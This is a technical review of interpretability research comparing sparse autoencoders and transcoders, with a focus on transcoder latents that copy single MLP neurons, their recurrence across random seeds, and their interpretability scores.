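*Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit for vision models, provides both transcoders and SAEs for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its SAEs read the residual stream. One set explains 99% of the variance in each of the first ten layers, but with an average of 758 to 1,008 active latents per image patch. The residual stream of this version of CLIP has 768 dimensions, so nine of the ten SAEs use more active latents than there are dimensions to reconstruct. Such SAEs could be very accurate without finding a sparse description. The table for these SAEs covers accuracy, sparsity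 and live latents but not interpretability.

*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) applies SAEs and transcoders to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences. According to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, the team used SAEs to disentangle the information in the model and transcoders to follow how that information changes. In that account, the two methods serve different purposes and are not alternatives to be ranked on interpretability.

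*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* trained a transcoder for every MLP in a version of Pythia-410M that predicts cell types from lists of genes. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. The transcoders preserve much, but far from all, of what the MLPs contribute.

The study describes each of its 20 sampled latents by a single token, usually a fragment of a gene name. So training a dictionary to predict an MLP's output doesn't prevent single-token latents, although the transcoder had fewer of them than the MLP-input SAE in the blind test on ordinary text. In a list of genes, the MLP's output may depend mainly on which fragment appears. The study has no SAE on the same layer for comparison, and the SAE studies it cites used other single-cell models, Geneformer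 and scGPT, so it's unclear whether the training target made any difference.

### Adding the identity to a skip transcoder

Paulo and colleagues see only one downside to transcoders, which is that researchers can train SAEs directly on the residual stream but have to train transcoders on a particular component. They suggest a way around this. Adding the identity matrix $I$ to a skip transcoder's linear path gives what they call a "residual stream transcoder":

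$$W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2 \;\approx\; \text{MLP}(x) + x.$$

The right-hand side is the residual stream after the MLP has added its output. Most models normalise the vector before it enters the MLP, so in practice the identity has to act on the unnormalised vector. In Pythia, the sum would also lack the attention output. Paulo and colleagues propose this conversion but do not test it.

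The conversion leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged, so every latent fires on the same tokens and keeps the same interpretability score. The error also stays the same, because $x$ appears in both the new target and the new output and cancels. Only the variance explained improves. Suppose the MLP's output has a variance of 1 and the transcoder leaves 0.2 of it unexplained, so it explains 80%. If the residual stream after the MLP has a variance of 10, the converted transcoder explains 98%.

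The higher figure would be misleading in a comparison with a residual-stream SAE, which has to pass everything it reconstructs through its latents. In the converted transcoder, any information that the MLP ignores passes through the identity matrix, so a researcher couldn't find or remove it using the latents. The conversion therefore doesn't solve the problem that kept Paulo and colleagues from using the unlearning and concept-erasure benchmarks.

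There is still no direct evidence for the suggestion that researchers train transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs. An MLP-input SAE reads nearly the same vector as a residual-stream SAE placed just before the MLP, so the closest evidence is the blind test on Pythia-410M, which found no clear difference in interpretability between transcoders and MLP-input SAEs.

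## Transcoder latents that copy single neurons

An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a transcoder can imitate the MLP partly by copying the neurons that matter most. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for these copies in 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many. This complicates the case for transcoders, because researchers turned to learned dictionaries such as transcoders when single neurons proved hard to interpret. If much of a transcoder's activity comes from copied neurons, either neurons are easier to interpret than researchers thought, or transcoder latents improve on them less than researchers thought.

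### Two directions for each gated neuron

To compare a latent with a neuron, one needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for the neuron. That takes some work in these models, because their MLPs are gated. Neuron $i$ computes two dot products with the input and combines them:

$$g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i.$$

The neuron then adds $a_i\, w^{\text{down}}_i$ to the MLP's output. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative numbers and close to $g_i$ for large positive ones, so a strongly active neuron has

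$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g_i + u_i)^2 - (g_i - u_i)^2\right].$$

The activation is therefore large and positive when the input matches the sum of the gate and up vectors. With $g = 3$ and $u = 3$, it is about 9. It is large and negative when the input matches the gate vector minus the up vector, and with $g = 3$ and $u = -3$ it is about −9. A negative activation writes the down vector with its sign reversed.

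Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two units, one for each sign, and give each unit one encoder direction and one decoder direction. This turns the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B into 20,480 units. The approximation holds only for strong activations when $g$ and $u$ are similar in size.

A latent counts as a neuron latent if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The best match among 20,480 random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine similarity below 0.1. In most of the transcoders, neuron latents form a separate cluster, though the threshold that best separates it ranges from 0.6 to 0.9.

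Neuron latents also fire on much the same tokens as their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took latent-neuron pairs with similar decoders from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B and used the neuron's activation to predict whether the latent fires. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher for pairs with an encoder similarity above 0.7, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 for pairs with a similarity between 0.3 and 0.7. A similar decoder alone therefore doesn't make a latent behave like a neuron.

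### A small share of latents and a large share of activity

The table shows neuron latents at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the first and second halves of each model's layers. The Gemma rows are for the sparser of the available transcoders.

| Model | Dictionary, early (%) | Dictionary, late (%) | Activations, early (%) | Activations, late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 3.6 | 27 | 48 |
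| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6 | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.5 | 10.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9 | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.6 | 7.9 | 42 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |

Neuron latents are a small part of most dictionaries but account for about half of the activations in the later layers of many models. Gemma 3 4B has almost none in its very first layers. With the looser threshold of 0.6, their share of activations two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models ranges from 58% in the 1B model to 83% in the 27B model. However, the share falls with depth in Qwen 3 1.7B, and it drops from 43% to 35% in Gemma 2 2B.

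The two kinds of percentage differ because neuron latents fire so often. At two-thirds depth in Gemma 3 4B, they fire on average more than 11 times as often as other live latents. The dictionary share is high for Llama 3.1 8B because its transcoder has 32,768 latents for an MLP with 28,672 signed units, so one latent per unit would leave only 4,096 for anything else.

Neuron latents are also common in the circuits that researchers build from transcoders. They make up at least 40% of the circuit latents in the last third of layers for eight of the nine transcoders tested this way, and 38% for the ninth.

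In one case study, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the part of Llama 3.1 8B that handles addition, which earlier researchers had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18. They found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the output, 63 of which closely match neurons. Removing those 63 cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94% to 75%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 cut accuracy to 31%, so the 24 may carry a backup copy of the information that matters only when the other 63 are gone.

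### Sort evaluations

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B using a sort evaluation, which needs no written descriptions. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages for unit A and ten for unit B, then asked which unit a further passage belonged to, so guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials for each setting, once with the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly and once with one passage from each tenth of the unit's activation range.

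Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder latents only on the passages that activated them most strongly. This fits the usual view that neurons are polysemantic, but the polysemanticity is mostly in their weaker activations.

However, a unit can pass this test without having a single meaning. A latent that fires on both buffers and the television character Buffy could do well, because its ten passages would probably include both, and the judge only has to match the extra passage to one of them.

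The result suggests one way a neuron latent might be cleaner than the neuron it copies. On the same layer, a neuron latent typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the neuron's contexts. If the latent does not fire when the neuron's activation is weak, it leaves out many of the passages that make the neuron look polysemantic. A researcher could get some of the same benefit by ignoring the neuron's weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run the sort evaluation on neuron latents separately, so it is unknown how much of the transcoder's lead comes from this effect.

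### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked whether the remaining latents correspond to anything in the MLP. One of their tests uses the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each coordinate of the output changes with each coordinate of the input. For a transcoder without a skip connection, it is a sum over the latents active on that token:

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top},$$

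where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Because the sum splits by latent, one can calculate it for neuron latents alone or for the others alone, then measure the cosine similarity with the MLP's true Jacobian, treating each matrix as one long vector.

For Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's similarity is about 0.3. The latents that copy single neurons reach nearly the same similarity on their own, while the remaining latents reach only about 0.05. The neuron-copying latents also account for nearly all the similarity in the later layers of the 12B and 27B models.

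Even a similarity of 0.3 is low, since a matrix that similar to its target captures at most 9% of the target's squared norm. Yet the same transcoder explains about 84% of the variance in the MLP's output at layer 22. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output on ordinary tokens, and nothing in the loss requires its output to change as the MLP's does when the input changes slightly.

This matters for circuit analysis, where researchers want to know what would happen if an earlier latent were different. But the test gives neuron latents an advantage. The MLP's Jacobian is a weighted sum of one matrix per neuron, so any latent that matches a neuron's input and output weights also matches one of the terms. A latent that summarises what fifty neurons do together might predict the output well and still agree poorly with each term. The test also concerns very small changes to the input, whereas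 switching a latent off is a large change.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. The pruned MLPs changed the model's next-token predictions less than transcoders did, but reconstructed the original MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison is a little uneven, because the training loss for the linear map included the change in predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the output.

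### Which latents return with another random seed

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn many of the same latents if those latents reflect the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with $k = 64$. A latent counts as recurring if its encoder and decoder both have a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other run.

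| Latents in dictionary | Latents that recur | Neuron latents | Neuron latents that recur (%) | Other latents that recur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 94 | 9 |
| 65,536 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 94 | 6 |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 94 | 5 |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 89 | 3 |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 11,500 | 91 | 1 |

Nearly all neuron latents recur at every dictionary width, and very few other latents do. The number of recurring latents only slightly more than doubles when the dictionary is made 32 times as wide, and it ends up close to the number of signed neurons in the layer (20,480). The recurring latents' share of activations falls from 30% in the narrowest dictionary to 14% in the widest.

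The strongest evidence against a general conclusion comes from the same researchers' JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent fires only when it exceeds its own learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. In the transcoder with 262,144 latents, about 67,000 recur but only 13,000 are neuron latents, so at least 54,000 of the recurring latents are not neuron latents. These make up more than a quarter of the live latents.

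The activation rule is not the only cause. In a TopK transcoder trained with the same code as the JumpReLU transcoders, 28,000 latents recur, and at least 14,000 of them are not neuron latents. Those 14,000 make up at least a fifth of the live latents that don't copy neurons, compared with 3% at the same width in the table. The claim in Shabalin and Piotrowski's introduction that "only neuron features reoccur across random seeds" is therefore too strong for their own results. They acknowledge that they have not worked out what the many recurring latents in JumpReLU transcoders represent.

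### Latents that stay near their random start

In TopK training, the encoders of many latents stay close to their random starting directions. After 15,000 steps, the median similarity between an encoder and its starting direction was close to zero for neuron latents and 0.48 for other latents, many of which were above 0.8. Neuron latents fire more often and so receive more updates, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this did not fully explain the difference.

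With JumpReLU training, by contrast, most live latents turned far from their starting directions in the one run with saved starting weights, whether or not they matched a neuron. The latents that stayed close were mostly dead.

Shabalin and Piotrowski present the Jacobian, seed and starting-direction results as three independent pieces of evidence, but a latent that keeps part of its random start will also tend to fail the seed test. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same direction for a latent, and each encoder also keeps a similarity of $c$ with its own, unrelated starting direction. The similarity between the two encoders is then about

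$$1 - c^2.$$

This is 0.77 at $c = 0.48$, which passes, but only 0.64 at $c = 0.6$, which fails even though the learned parts are identical. Leftover randomness could therefore hide a lot of agreement between runs. It can also hide resemblance to neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that their definition of a neuron latent is not robust for this reason.

Longer training might help. These transcoders were trained on about 500 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for those in the interpretability comparison by Paulo and colleagues.

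The training loss does little to determine the encoder, since two transcoders can be almost equally accurate while one resembles the neurons far more closely. In a dictionary of 262,144 latents, initializing latents from neurons instead of randomly raised the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. In a matched pair with $k = 32$, the transcoder initialized from neurons left 20.9% of the variance unexplained, and the randomly initialized one left 19.5%.

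### SAEs and transcoders trained from different seeds

SAEs depend on the random seed too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different seeds on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two latents had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, 42% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. For an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared.

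These percentages cannot be directly compared with those for transcoders. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as dictionaries get wider or use more active latents, and rises with training time. In an extreme example from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable after 1 billion tokens at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none at $k = 256$.

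An appendix by Shabalin and Piotrowski comes closest to a direct comparison. They trained two MLP-output SAEs on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with settings similar to those of their transcoders. The figures below are for dictionaries with 262,144 latents and $k = 64$.

| | Transcoder | MLP-output SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that recur | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Neuron latents, share of dictionary | 5.4% | 4.4% |
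| Neuron latents, share of activations | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Neuron latents that recur | 89% | 83% |
| Other latents that recur | 3.1% | 1.2% |

An SAE on the MLP's output cannot match a neuron's input direction, so each SAE latent's encoder and decoder vectors were both compared with the neuron's output direction. The threshold for counting a latent as a neuron latent was also lowered from 0.7 to 0.5 for the SAE. The SAE still had fewer neuron latents than the transcoder under this looser threshold, so the difference is probably real. It is also plausible because only the transcoder reads the MLP's input, which determines which neurons fire.

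The top row doesn't depend on the threshold for neuron latents. It favours the transcoder, but it comes from only one pair of transcoders and one pair of SAEs, all on one layer, and more than 90% of latents fail to recur in both pairs. No other study appears to have compared seeds for SAEs and transcoders on the same model.

A latent that does not recur across training runs is not necessarily arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared. Latents that almost never reappeared still lay in much the same low-dimensional subspace in every run. The SAEs seem to learn the same subspace each time but divide it along different axes. In a synthetic test with 100 known units, the 80 spread through the whole space reappeared almost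 every time, while the 20 confined to a single plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

However, switching off stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire. More training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. JumpReLU SAEs had fewer unstable latents than TopK SAEs, a difference in the same direction as the one in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders.

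### Meanings that no single neuron isolates

Transcoders do learn some things that individual neurons do not show. In the test on two-word phrases, many transcoder latents activated most strongly on a passage containing the right phrase, but almost no neurons did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe another case, in which Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons at layer 22 are active, but none of them is specific to the colour. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colours in general, and a third on similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has two latents whose top-activating passages all involve the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors approximates each latent's decoder well, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the closest single neuron.

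So these latents combine several neurons, each with more than one meaning, into a unit with a single meaning. The *Gemma Scope 2* transcoder for the same layer instead represents the word with copies of the three neurons, and one copy still mixes "red" with "transparent".

Many of the other latents may relate to neurons in a similar way. When latents in a TopK transcoder for this layer fired, their closest neuron was among the 128 most active neurons 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. This would be expected if latents often pick out one part of a neuron's activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a transcoder with only latents of this kind, giving each neuron 16 latents that can fire only when the neuron is strongly active. It left 22.1% of the variance unexplained, only slightly more than the 19.5% for an ordinary transcoder.

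Such combinations can also make a circuit smaller. When Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT2-small completes a span of years, they kept only the most variable latents or neurons in one MLP and switched off the rest. A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. GPT2-small has no gated neurons, and the experiment predates the search for neuron latents, so nobody knows how many of those transcoder latents copied single neurons.

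Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model uses latents like those for phrases and "red". Their interpretability tests used language models as judges, with no systematic human evaluation. Their main results cover base models without the mixture-of-experts design that many newer models use.

### Neuron copies and the interpretability scores

Copied neurons cannot explain most of the transcoders' lead over SAEs in Paulo and colleagues' scores. In a released skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with the same width and $k$ as theirs, 11.7% of latents two thirds of the way through the model are neuron latents, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 60. The SAE's average fuzzing score was 77.2%. If all 60 neuron latents scored 100% and the other latents matched the SAE's average, the transcoder's average would be less than 3 points higher than the SAE's, but the actual gap was 8.5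 points. The rest of the gap has to come from the other latents, unless the scored layers had far more neuron latents than this one.

Those other latents may be easier to describe than SAE latents even if most of them would not reappear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose found that SAE latents shared by more seeds had higher detection scores on average, but many latents unique to one seed also scored well. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 87% but had no close counterpart in the other SAE.

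Checking for recurrence can also reveal a failure that interpretability scores don't detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the SAEs could still get high detection scores, but the proportion of stable latents fell sharply. Showing that transcoder latents are cleaner, meaning closer to the model's own units, would therefore require evidence of recurrence as well as a better score.

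The trade-off is different when tracing a circuit in a late layer, where about half of the active latents may be neuron copies. For that half, the alternative is to use the MLP's own neurons, which need no further training and do not change with the transcoder's seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only the 64 or so most active neurons on each token and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. Scoring neuron latents, other recurring latents and non-recurring latents separately, in both transcoders and SAEs, would show which groups account for the transcoder's advantage.
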